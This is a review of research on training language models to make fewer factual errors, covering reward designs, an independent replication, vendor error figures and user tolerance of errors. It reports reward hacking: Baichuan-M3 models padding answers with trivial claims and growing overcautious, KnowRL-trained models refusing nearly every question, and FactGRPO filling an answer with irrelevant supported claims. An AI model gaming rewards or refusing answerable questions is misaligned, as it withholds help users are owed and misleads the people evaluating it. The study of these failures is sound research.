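A strict reward penalises errors but not omissions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a reward of 1 for answers in which every factual sentence was supported and 0 for all others. This is harsher than Binary RAR, because one unsupported sentence loses the reward even if nothing contradicts it. In early runs with one model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones.

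Their remedy was to give each question a rubric, a checklist of the points that a useful answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a list, and a third model merged the two. Required points make up 80% of the coverage score, and optional points earn the remaining 20% only once the answer has covered all the required ones. The combined reward is:

0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · W

G is 1 if every factual sentence is supported and 0 otherwise, C is the coverage score, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on FACTS Grounding, a test in which the model answers from a supplied document. Each figure averages two judges' scores.

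| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| Support only, all or nothing | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 71% | 55% | 8.9 |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 58% | 75% | 15.4 |
| Rubric only | 25% | 85% | 28.4 |

The strict reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers and halved the number of factual sentences per answer. The rubric alone had the opposite effect, and the combined reward improved on the original model in both respects. For a second model, a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the combined reward was clearly better than the strict one. About 77% of answers were fully supported with the combined reward, compared with 76% with the strict one, and coverage was 70% compared with 42%.

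The combined reward favours accuracy more than the description "soft" suggests. A fully supported answer earns at least 0.5, and an answer with an unsupported sentence earns at most 0.5, however complete it is. Coverage matters when two answers have the same verdict on support. For example, if every answer to a hard question contains an error, a binary reward gives them all 0 and the model learns nothing, whereas the rubric still gives the most complete answer the highest score.

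The rubric scores partly measure what the training rewarded, so a gain in coverage is expected. Creative writing is a better test of side effects because a different judge compared the responses without a rubric. Qwen3-4B's win rate against a fixed competitor fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after training on the strict reward and rose to 29.2% after training on the combined one. This is evidence against the idea that binary rewards are generally safe for other skills. Binary RAR may do better because it tolerates unsupported details, but the two studies also used different prompts and training settings.

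### Assigning credit to single claims

All these rewards give one number to a whole answer, so a false claim in a good answer becomes more probable along with the true ones. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLFH (reinforcement learning for hallucination), which rewards individual statements instead.

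In RLFH, the model being trained also acts as the judge. It splits its answer into statements, compares each with passages from Wikipedia, and labels it correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. It also rates how informative each statement is from 1 to 5. Multiplying the two judgments gives a reward that is positive for correct statements, negative for wrong or unverifiable ones, and larger in magnitude for more informative ones. The training program matches each statement to the original text and places its reward on the token where the statement ends. Each sentence also gets a separate reward for informativeness, to discourage refusals and very brief answers.

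Rewarding smaller units of text made answers more accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, average precision over three tests was 63.9% before training. Wen, Lou and colleagues raised it to 64.7% with one reward per response, 66.9% with one per sentence and 68.6% with one per statement. Qwen2.5 7B improved in the same order, though by less. It also answered fewer of the biography prompts (59% instead of 73%). Its biographies contained fewer wrong statements (15.5 instead of 23.1) but also fewer correct ones (17.5 instead of 20.9).

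The informativeness reward did not always prevent short answers. When a different model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, judged Llama's statements, the number of correct statements per biography fell from 17.7 to 5.7. When Llama judged its own statements throughout training, the number stayed at 17.3. The researchers acknowledge that a model judging itself may approve its own errors. Wikipedia passages reduce this risk but do not remove it, because the same model interprets them.

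A wrong verdict does more harm when it applies to a specific piece of text. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each verdict by how much it seems to depend on evidence. Its checker scores a claim from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported), then scores it again after the program deletes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim. If the score changes a lot, the verdict probably rested on that sentence, but if it hardly changes, the checker may have been reacting to wording or irrelevant text. In a pilot with three checkers, human annotators more often agreed with verdicts whose scores changed more.

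The size of the change, Δ, sets a weight w between 0 and 1:

w = sigmoid((Δ − 0.16) / 0.2)

The tokens that express the claim then get the advantage (1 − w)A + w · r · |A|, where A is the advantage of the whole response and r is the checker's score. Suppose a response is better than average, with A = 1, but contains a claim that scores −0.8. If deleting the key sentence moves the score to −0.1, then Δ is 0.7, w is 0.94 and the claim's tokens get −0.69, so training makes them less probable. If deleting the sentence doesn't change the score, w is 0.31 and the tokens get +0.44, because the method gives the checker's verdict less weight than the advantage of the whole response.

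FARCA's gains were modest. Xie, Zheng and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters and applied the factual rewards to the models' reasoning instead of to long final answers. On four factual tests, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 17.9 before training, 23.2 after ordinary GRPO on the same data and 25.4 with FARCA, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training on right and wrong final answers. Removing FARCA's reliability weights lowered the average to 24.4, and spreading each verdict over its whole sentence lowered it by about as much. *BALTO* (2026) makes the related criticism that some earlier token-level methods still depend on a score for the whole response and others do not balance credit between tokens.

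### Giving some errors more weight

In medicine, a wrong diagnosis matters more than a wrong background detail, so counting errors equally makes little sense. *Baichuan-M3* describes a reward meant to reflect this difference. It starts from a task score between 0 and 1, based on a checklist of clinical criteria, and subtracts a penalty for claims that a search-based checker refutes or cannot confirm.

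A simple penalty, the share of claims that were refuted or uncertain, led to two kinds of reward hacking. Models diluted their errors with correct but unimportant statements, since two errors in 40 claims incur half the penalty of two in 20. They also became too cautious and shortened their answers. Baichuan's developers responded by grouping claims with the same meaning, so that repeating a fact no longer helps, and by weighting each remaining claim. The new penalty is the weighted share of refuted or uncertain claims.

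The report presents these weights as concentrating penalties on core diagnostic statements. Each weight measures how similar a claim is to the closest sentence in the answer, using numerical representations of meaning. This may separate central claims from marginal ones, but it does not measure harm, so a wrong dose and a wrong date could have the same weight. To match the penalty to the harm an error could cause, the formula would also need a judgment of clinical severity.

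The penalty also depends on the task score. It is almost zero for answers that score below 0.75, reaches half strength at 0.85 and is nearly full above 0.95, so that the model learns to give useful answers before it is penalized much for errors. This could backfire in a model that makes many errors. If the weighted share of bad claims is above about 20%, an answer with a task score of 0.95 gets a lower reward than one with 0.75, because only the better answer is penalized significantly.

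Baichuan-M3's error rates were far below that level. With the factual reward, refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, fell from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, the simple penalty reduced errors by a similar amount but lowered the HealthBench score much more. The developers also probed the model's internal knowledge and found that the remaining errors more often matched what the model had learned. They conclude that the training mainly stopped the model from contradicting its own knowledge and did not add new facts.

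### Separating what the model considers from what it says

Rewarding the final answer does not explicitly teach a model to keep a doubtful idea in its reasoning but leave it out of the answer. *Only Say What You Know* trains this skill directly with a method called calibration-aware generation. VeriScore checks each step of a model's reasoning, and a program labels the step reliable or unreliable based on the share of its claims that are supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, removing or softening anything that came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new. The model learns by imitation to produce the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer. Smaller models then get a second round of training, in which a larger trained model guides them on their own answers.

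Imitation alone raised Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5 to 71.8 on VeriScore's combined measure of precision and detail. Reinforcement learning reached about 68 with either VeriScore or Binary RAR as the reward, and neither reward clearly helped the two smaller Qwen3 models. Training Llama to abstain from whole questions lowered its score to 24.2, because refusing a long-form question also discards the parts the model could have answered correctly.

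The Qwen3 models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter, but their reasoning only 3% to 13% shorter. The labels seem to control what the model includes, since answers grew longer when the researchers changed unreliable labels to reliable ones and shorter when they did the reverse. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the comparison may favour this method somewhat.

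*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives each claim a confidence score instead of a binary label. A program keeps the claims above a chosen threshold and turns them into a fluent answer. The training rewards relevant answers, claims that can be checked, and claims that are faithful to the model's reasoning. Because filtering happens after scoring, a developer could use a high threshold for medical questions and a low one for trivia without retraining the model.

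## Do the training gains hold up, and how often do current systems err?

Most of the training results so far come from the teams that designed the methods, and each team chose its own starting model, test questions and judge. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to repeat five of these methods and compare them on equal terms. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results, and in a common test no method made the model substantially more accurate. The models people use have improved, but it is hard to tell how much of this comes from training for factual accuracy.

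### Repeating the published experiments

The five methods are FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. Amatya and colleagues use the name FactGRPO for the claim-checking reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. FAITH (2026) uses repeated answers to estimate whether a model knows the answer to a question, adds the estimate to the prompt, and rewards the reply accordingly.

Amatya and colleagues first followed each team's procedure as closely as the released material allowed. FLAME's developers had released no code. The researchers asked all five teams about discrepancies, and only FAITH's had replied by the time of writing.

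| Result | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: gain in biography precision over standard training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME: win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: change in combined score after retraining Gemma 2B | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL: accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO: gain in biography precision | 21.2 points | 1.1 points |
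| FAITH: gain in precision from reinforcement learning | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FLAME's results, FLAME improved accuracy compared with standard training but made answers less helpful, which its developers had not found. Amatya and colleagues had to use substitute reward models and a newer judge, which may explain part of the difference. The preference stage lowered precision from 53.9% to 51.6% with standard DPO and from 54.6% to 54.2% with FLAME's version, so most of FLAME's advantage came from its smaller drop. In the original figures, DPO also lowered precision in both cases, but 4.8 of the 5.6 points of FLAME's advantage were already there after supervised fine-tuning.

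FactAlign's results depended on who trained the model. The Llama 3 8B model that Huang and Chen trained and released made 19% fewer unsupported claims per answer than the original (12.0 instead of 14.7) and 6% more supported ones (32.4 instead of 30.5). Both improvements are too large to be noise. But when Amatya and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with FactAlign themselves, its score fell. They had left out the general-purpose preference data that Huang and Chen mixed in, and Huang and Chen had also seen no gain without it.

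KnowRL's score held up only because the metric ignores refusals. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released model refused 93%, compared with 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. When Amatya and colleagues trained the model again, it refused about 97% or more of questions by the end of four of the five runs. Those four runs either skipped the preparatory fine-tuning or used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the published rate.

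KnowRL's reward encourages a model to refuse every question. A refusal earns 1 point, while a model that is right 2% of the time loses an average of 0.94 points each time it tries to answer.

The FactGRPO and FAITH comparisons are less fair to the original methods. Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, 11% of the published number. They omitted FAITH's final stage, which corrects answers with retrieved text, because they lacked the data for it. The full FAITH system had gained about ten points, far more than its reinforcement learning stage did alone.

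### One model, four tests

Amatya and colleagues compared the five methods directly by applying each to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model while its own weights stay fixed. They tested each version on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 817 TruthfulQA questions, 495 requests for biographies, and a set of 253 other fact-seeking requests called Alpaca-Fact. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore checked the long ones.

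The table gives the results for short answers. The share of wrong answers is what remains after right answers and abstentions.

| Model | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Abstained | TruthfulQA: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before factuality training | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% |
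| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0% | 17.0% |

FactGRPO and FAITH gave the most right answers on SimpleQA by guessing. FactGRPO's share of wrong answers more than tripled, and FAITH answered every question and got 95% wrong. Both also lost much of their accuracy on TruthfulQA. The other three methods stayed within two points of the original model.

The long answers changed less, except for FAITH's. This table gives the average numbers of supported and unsupported claims in each answer.

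| Model | Claims per biography, supported / unsupported | Precision | Claims per Alpaca-Fact answer, supported / unsupported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before factuality training | 12.0 / 15.6 | 35.1% | 19.9 / 9.5 | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 10.6 / 12.9 | 33.8% | 18.2 / 8.4 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 / 15.4 | 34.3% | 18.1 / 10.0 | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 / 18.5 | 28.1% | 20.8 / 12.3 | 58.2% |
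| FactGRPO | 10.1 / 15.3 | 34.2% | 17.6 / 7.8 | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 0.4 / 0.2 | 37.4% | 0.1 / under 0.1 | 10.1% |

FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because fine-tuning on very short answers had cut its average biography from 274 words to three. Among the other methods, only FactGRPO produced a statistically significant improvement. With irrelevant claims removed, its combined score for precision and detail on biographies rose from 0.325 to 0.342. This gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers slightly raised the target number of claims.

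The comparison could detect a difference of less than two points in that score, so a 20-point gain like those in the original papers would have been obvious.

The preference and reinforcement learning stages contributed very little. Amatya and colleagues also tested the models after supervised fine-tuning alone and found that the later stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points. FactGRPO's drop on TruthfulQA had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, when the model scored 23.6%. Reinforcement learning then corrected 38 of its wrong answers but made 42 of its correct answers wrong. The supervised examples had already set the length and format of the answers, which probably left the later stage little room to change the scores.

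### What the factuality scores miss

VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even one irrelevant to the question. In one FactGRPO run, the model was asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez. It answered that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The factual part of the reward was 0.93 out of 1.

Amatya and colleagues present this as reward hacking. The reward rises with the number of irrelevant claims, and its relevance term, worth at most 0.1, is too small to offset the effect. But their data do not show that training taught the model to pad its answers. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest share among the models that wrote at length; the highest was 46%. FactGRPO's average reward also hardly rose during the shortened training. The model may learn to pad only after longer training, as happened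 in the original experiments that rewarded only precision and detail.

Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. But the filter removes too many claims. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

The evidence source matters even more. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the original model's precision fell from 35% to 14%. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from slightly below the original model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. If the researchers had used only Wikipedia, they would have reported a real gain for FactGRPO.

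Other choices also move the scores:

- VeriScore extracted an identical list of claims from the same answer in fewer than half of cases when the researchers ran it twice.
- The combined score for one unchanged set of biographies was 0.44 with a target of five claims and 0.33 with a target of 29.
- Replacing GPT-4o with an open model as judge changed up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA.
- A new version of the question set for FactAlign shifted the scores of an unchanged model by about 19 points.
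- FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact was 10% when answers without any claims counted as zero and 78% when the researchers left those answers out.

A human check of 300 claims suggests that VeriScore rejects too many claims. Where the two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates held for all biographies, the original model's true precision would be about 57% (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35), rather than the 35% VeriScore gives. This estimate is rough because the sample was not representative and the annotators agreed on only 78% of claims.

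A checker with these faults can still be used to compare two models if its errors affect both equally. But most of the methods differed from the original model by only one to three points, and using a different checker could reverse differences that small.

### How much the negative result shows

The study tested one model with 8 billion parameters, in English only, and ran training once with each method. Larger models could give different results, as could training all the weights instead of adapters. FactGRPO's original developers trained all the weights, for about nine times as many steps.

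The common comparison also did not test FLAME faithfully. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples written by people and by Llama 2 70B, which had learned different facts. FLAME was designed to avoid that mismatch.

The gains also depend on the starting model. Several of the original gains came from training weak models, such as Llama 2 or small base models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already gone through Meta's own preference training and abstained on 81% of SimpleQA questions, so teaching it to abstain could remove fewer errors.

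The results are therefore good evidence that these methods are fragile and that a developer who copies one into a new setting shouldn't expect the published gain. They are weaker evidence about what the methods can do at full scale. The FactAlign model that Huang and Chen released did better than its starting model in an independent test, even though the attempt to retrain it failed.

### OpenAI's tests of its own models

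Developers of commercial models can train for longer and adjust every part of the process, and OpenAI reports large gains. It publishes a system card, a document describing safety tests, with each major release. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, covers three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy prompts like those people send to ChatGPT, conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and hard medical, legal and financial questions.

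A language model with web access checked the answers for false claims. On all three sets, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer errors on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% fewer on the other two sets.

Testing on user-flagged conversations can exaggerate progress. If some of the flagged errors happened by chance, the old model would avoid them on a second attempt, and so would a new model that is no more accurate. But that would not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol improved just as much on the fact-heavy prompts, which OpenAI did not choose for containing past mistakes.

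Shorter answers could account for a little of the improvement because they contain fewer claims. On HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If the error rate per claim stayed the same, that would lower the error rate per answer by at most about a fifth.

The choice of comparison model matters more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on user-flagged conversations, although it repeated the specific flagged errors significantly less often. GPT-5.5 was stronger than GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick default for everyday chats. Someone already using GPT-5.5 would probably have noticed much less than a 60% improvement.

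People who used the default model benefited from successive gains. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which collects companies' published claims, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. If OpenAI used the same prompts both times and the later 60% reduction also refers to false claims, the two reductions together removed about 81% of false claims, leaving 19% (0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19).

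Newer models continue the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra makes "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on user-flagged conversations, with the largest gains when the model spends little time reasoning. OpenAI also gave the models tasks that normally require a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. Such omissions matter because users may trust an answer more if they think the model looked it up.

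Progress has not been steady, however. In a 2025 OpenAI card comparing two versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, right answers fell from 46% to 44% between August and October, and wrong ones rose from 49% to 52%. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reported complaints from developers that GPT-6.2 hallucinates more. The article appeared within hours of the model's release, so these were first impressions, not a measured rate.

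OpenAI warns that these prompts are all deliberately difficult and that error rates on them do not reflect ordinary use. Its figures for GPT-5.2 came from prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. According to Aigazine, a news site that summarised the card, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking on both measures (1.5% and 8.8%, compared with 1.1% and 7.3%).

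Even these figures are hard to compare with older ones. In OpenAI's earlier chart, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. In the newer test, the rate per claim was about a quarter as high, but the rate per response was about 50% higher. At least part of this difference must come from a change in the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error.

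Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. OpenAI has since released cards for smaller models, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The only test that either card lists under hallucinations uses conversations flagged by users, so neither gives a hallucination rate for typical questions.

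None of these cards shows which training step caused the gains. From one model to the next, OpenAI may change the pretraining data, the model's size, the preference data, the rewards, and how the model reasons and searches. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* credits methods "similar" to those used for GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't single out one for factual accuracy. According to the July card, larger models tend to be more accurate, which suggests that some of the progress would have happened without factuality training. To isolate the effect of a reward for true claims, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ only in that reward.

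### A test that separates knowledge from guessing

Independent tests make it easier to compare models from different companies. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. It reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
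- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining costs nothing. The confidence threshold is therefore 50%.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right, including those it answered partly or not at all.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrong. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions where it gave a wrong answer, is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

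Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has a hallucination rate of 4%. The difference between the two models is smaller than it looks from their rates of 57% and 4%, because the rates have different denominators. A model that gets fewer questions right has more opportunities to abstain. The three highest net scores all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, and the third is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is at most 64. Given its 4% hallucination rate, it must have answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly.

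Suppose that it got 60% right. The two models would compare as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate | Share of full answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 60% right | 60% | 1.6% | 38.4% | 58 | 4% | 97% |

Fable 5.2 would give 19 more right answers and about ten more wrong ones per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon. It would be the better choice if a wrong answer harms the user less than 1.8 times as much as a right answer helps. If a wrong answer does more harm than that, Gemini 4 Carbon would be better, despite its lower net score.

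A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, presumably because it declines most questions.

"Hallucination rate" also has no standard definition. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports a rate of 49%, which appears to be the share of all SimpleQA questions that the model answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. GPT-5 did not answer 54% of the questions correctly, so the same results would give a rate of 91% (49/54).

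Artificial Analysis introduced the current version of the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. It keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, the average scores on public and private questions differed by 0.2 points, so there is little sign that developers trained their models on the public ones.

### Errors in AI search

AI search systems look up web pages before they answer, so they don't have to rely on what the model learned in training. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, are the most widely seen example. Oumi, an AI company, tested them for The New York Times with questions from SimpleQA. It found 85% of the answers correct in its first round and 91% a few months later, after Google moved to a newer model. Google replied that the analysis was flawed and that the questions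 did not reflect what people search for.

Google's objection has some merit, because OpenAI's researchers built SimpleQA from obscure questions that an earlier model often got wrong, and many everyday searches are easier. But SimpleQA questions have short, undisputed answers that are usually on the web, whereas people often ask search engines about things that are disputed, changing or badly documented. The error rate for real searches could therefore be lower or higher than 9%.

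The result suggests that looking things up helps a lot. In the February 2026 experiment with four models, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory.

Answers about the news look much worse. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers. The 45% includes faults other than factual errors. The most common was poor sourcing, such as missing or misleading references, in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

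The table puts the main figures side by side.

| System | Questions | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, as reported by Aigazine | Prompts like those in ChatGPT | A response with a major false claim | 5.8% |
| Google's AI Overviews, tested by Oumi | Short questions with one right answer | A wrong answer | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, tested by Artificial Analysis | Difficult recall questions | A wrong answer | 12% |
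| Four assistants, tested by the EBU and BBC | Questions about the news | An answer with a major accuracy problem | 20% |

AI Overviews' lower error rate does not mean they are more reliable than Claude Fable 5.2, because the two were tested differently. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2's recall after removing the easy questions, while Google's system could search for the answers. Fable 5.2 could also lower its error rate by abstaining, as it did on up to 9% of the questions. If both systems had the same questions and the same access to the web, Fable 5.2 could easily have the lower error rate.

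The news study differs from the others in several ways. An answer about current events contains many claims, any of which can be wrong, and the facts may have changed since the model was trained or since the pages it found were written. Professional journalists judged the answers, and they may notice missing context that an automatic grader would not. The answers date from mid-2025, so the models that produced them are several generations old.

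Changes within one test are more informative than differences between tests. Oumi's two rounds used the same kind of questions and the same standard of correctness, and the share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9%, a 40% reduction. At the later rate, a person who looked up ten such facts would still have about a 61% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if the errors were independent.

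## What error rate do users accept?

In Oumi's later test, Google's AI Overviews got 9% of short factual questions wrong. Whether users accept such a rate depends on what "accept" means. The same person might say they would tolerate errors in at most 2% of answers, keep using a system that is wrong in 10%, and be better off without it if more than 5% are wrong. Surveys measure the first rate, and usage data show the second. The third depends on how much a right answer helps the user and how much a wrong one harms them.

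### Stated limits in medicine

The clearest figures on the error rates people say they accept come from hospitals. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a radiology department in Copenhagen that introduced a program to detect osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. The program misclassified its first patient. The team then asked colleagues at a morning meeting what error rate they would accept on such images. The average answer was 11.3% for human readers and 6.8% for AI.

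These averages come from an informal phone poll of 44 employees, some of them secretaries and administrators. The researchers excluded one person who would have accepted an 80% error rate from AI. Including that answer would raise the average for AI to 8.4% and narrow the gap with humans from 4.5 points to 3.3. The average limit for AI was also lower than the error rates measured for the program and for people. The program had an error rate of 13% in an earlier validation, and human readers in a research setting had disagreed with experts on 10% to 14% of knees.

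Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues ran a more careful survey for *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026). In 2025 they mailed questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the other adults replied. The questionnaire covered three tasks: sorting patients with chest pain, sorting patients with sore throats, and detecting heart attacks from an electrocardiogram. For each task, the researchers gave the current human performance and asked how many patients an AI should be allowed to miss or refer needlessly. The table shows the answers for chest pain.

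| | Nurse | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, per 100 emergencies | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Referred needlessly, per 100 patients who need no referral | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups also demanded better-than-human accuracy in the other two tasks. An AI that missed ten emergencies and needlessly referred 50 patients would outperform the nurse on both counts but still fail both groups' standards. Both groups therefore wanted more accuracy than a new technology would need to improve on current care. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* points out in its introduction that even modest accuracy can save work and widen access to treatment.

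Other specialists have made similar demands. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* covered ophthalmology, dermatology, radiology and radiation oncology. It found that 64% of respondents wanted AI to beat the average specialist at screening for disease, and 80% wanted the same of AI that helps specialists make a diagnosis.

Part of this double standard may come from how researchers ask the question. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* describes a study in which patients with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding on their treatment. The error rate and the presence of a second reader mattered far more to them than whether a human or an AI made the decision. Several patients commented that doctors should not use AI at all, but the rankings showed no general objection to it.

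All these figures concern medicine, where errors can be serious and respondents can compare AI with trained professionals. They don't measure what error rate people would accept from a search engine or a chatbot.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose that a right answer is worth B to the user, an undetected wrong answer costs H, and having no answer is worth nothing. By the same calculation as for a model's confidence threshold, using a system that gets a share e of its answers wrong pays as long as:

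e < B / (B + H)

| Cost of an undetected wrong answer, if a right one is worth 1 | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

With matching values, a break-even error rate of 10% corresponds to a confidence threshold of 90%. The formula explains why one person can reasonably rely on a chatbot for trivia but refuse to use it for medical questions, even if its error rate is the same for both.

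At an error rate (e) of 9%, relying on unchecked answers is worthwhile if a wrong answer does less than about ten times as much harm as a right one does good. Journalists found a major accuracy problem in 20% of news answers, and at that rate the limit falls to four times. For a long answer, e is the chance that the part the user acts on is wrong, which may be much lower than the chance of an error somewhere in the text.

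Harm to patients can't explain the double standard in the Danish poll. By the formula, the 6.8% limit for AI makes sense if an error does about 14 times as much harm as a correct reading does good, and the 11.3% limit for humans makes sense if it does about eight times as much. But a misread X-ray does the patient the same harm whoever misreads it. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that staff feared unpredictable errors from AI and forgave human colleagues more easily. The Swedish public's limit of zero missed emergencies, which no nurse could meet either, would imply that a miss is infinitely harmful.

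Most users also have an alternative, such as a website or a colleague, which is sometimes wrong too. If the alternative has an error rate of e₀, and using AI saves time or money worth s, AI is the better choice as long as:

e < e₀ + s / (B + H)

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the time saved is worth 0.1. The AI can be wrong one percentage point more often than the alternative if an error is worth −9, but only 0.1 points more often if it is worth −99. Convenience can therefore justify using a noticeably less accurate source for trivia, but hardly ever for medicine. Even in medicine, though, AI has to outperform people under this formula only if switching to it has drawbacks of its own.

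### Errors that are easy to put right

H is the harm from an unnoticed error. If users catch nine out of ten wrong answers and lose nothing on those, the break-even error rate rises from 10% to 53% when H is 9, and from 1% to 9% when H is 99. How easily users can spot and correct errors may therefore matter more than how often errors occur.

For an experiment in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built an email assistant that highlights meeting requests and offers to add them to the user's calendar. Participants used it to deal with 20 emails, and each version of the assistant misjudged ten. One version highlighted eight emails that contained no request and missed two that did. The other made two false alarms and missed eight requests.

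The 325 participants gave the version with more false alarms a higher acceptance rating (5.65 versus 5.12 on a seven-point scale). They also judged it to be 13 percentage points more accurate, although both versions were right half the time. The researchers had expected people to prefer fewer false alarms, as many designers assume. Kocielnik and colleagues think false alarms were more acceptable because they are easier to recover from. A user can ignore a mistaken highlight at a glance, but a missed request means reading the email more carefully and entering the meeting by hand.

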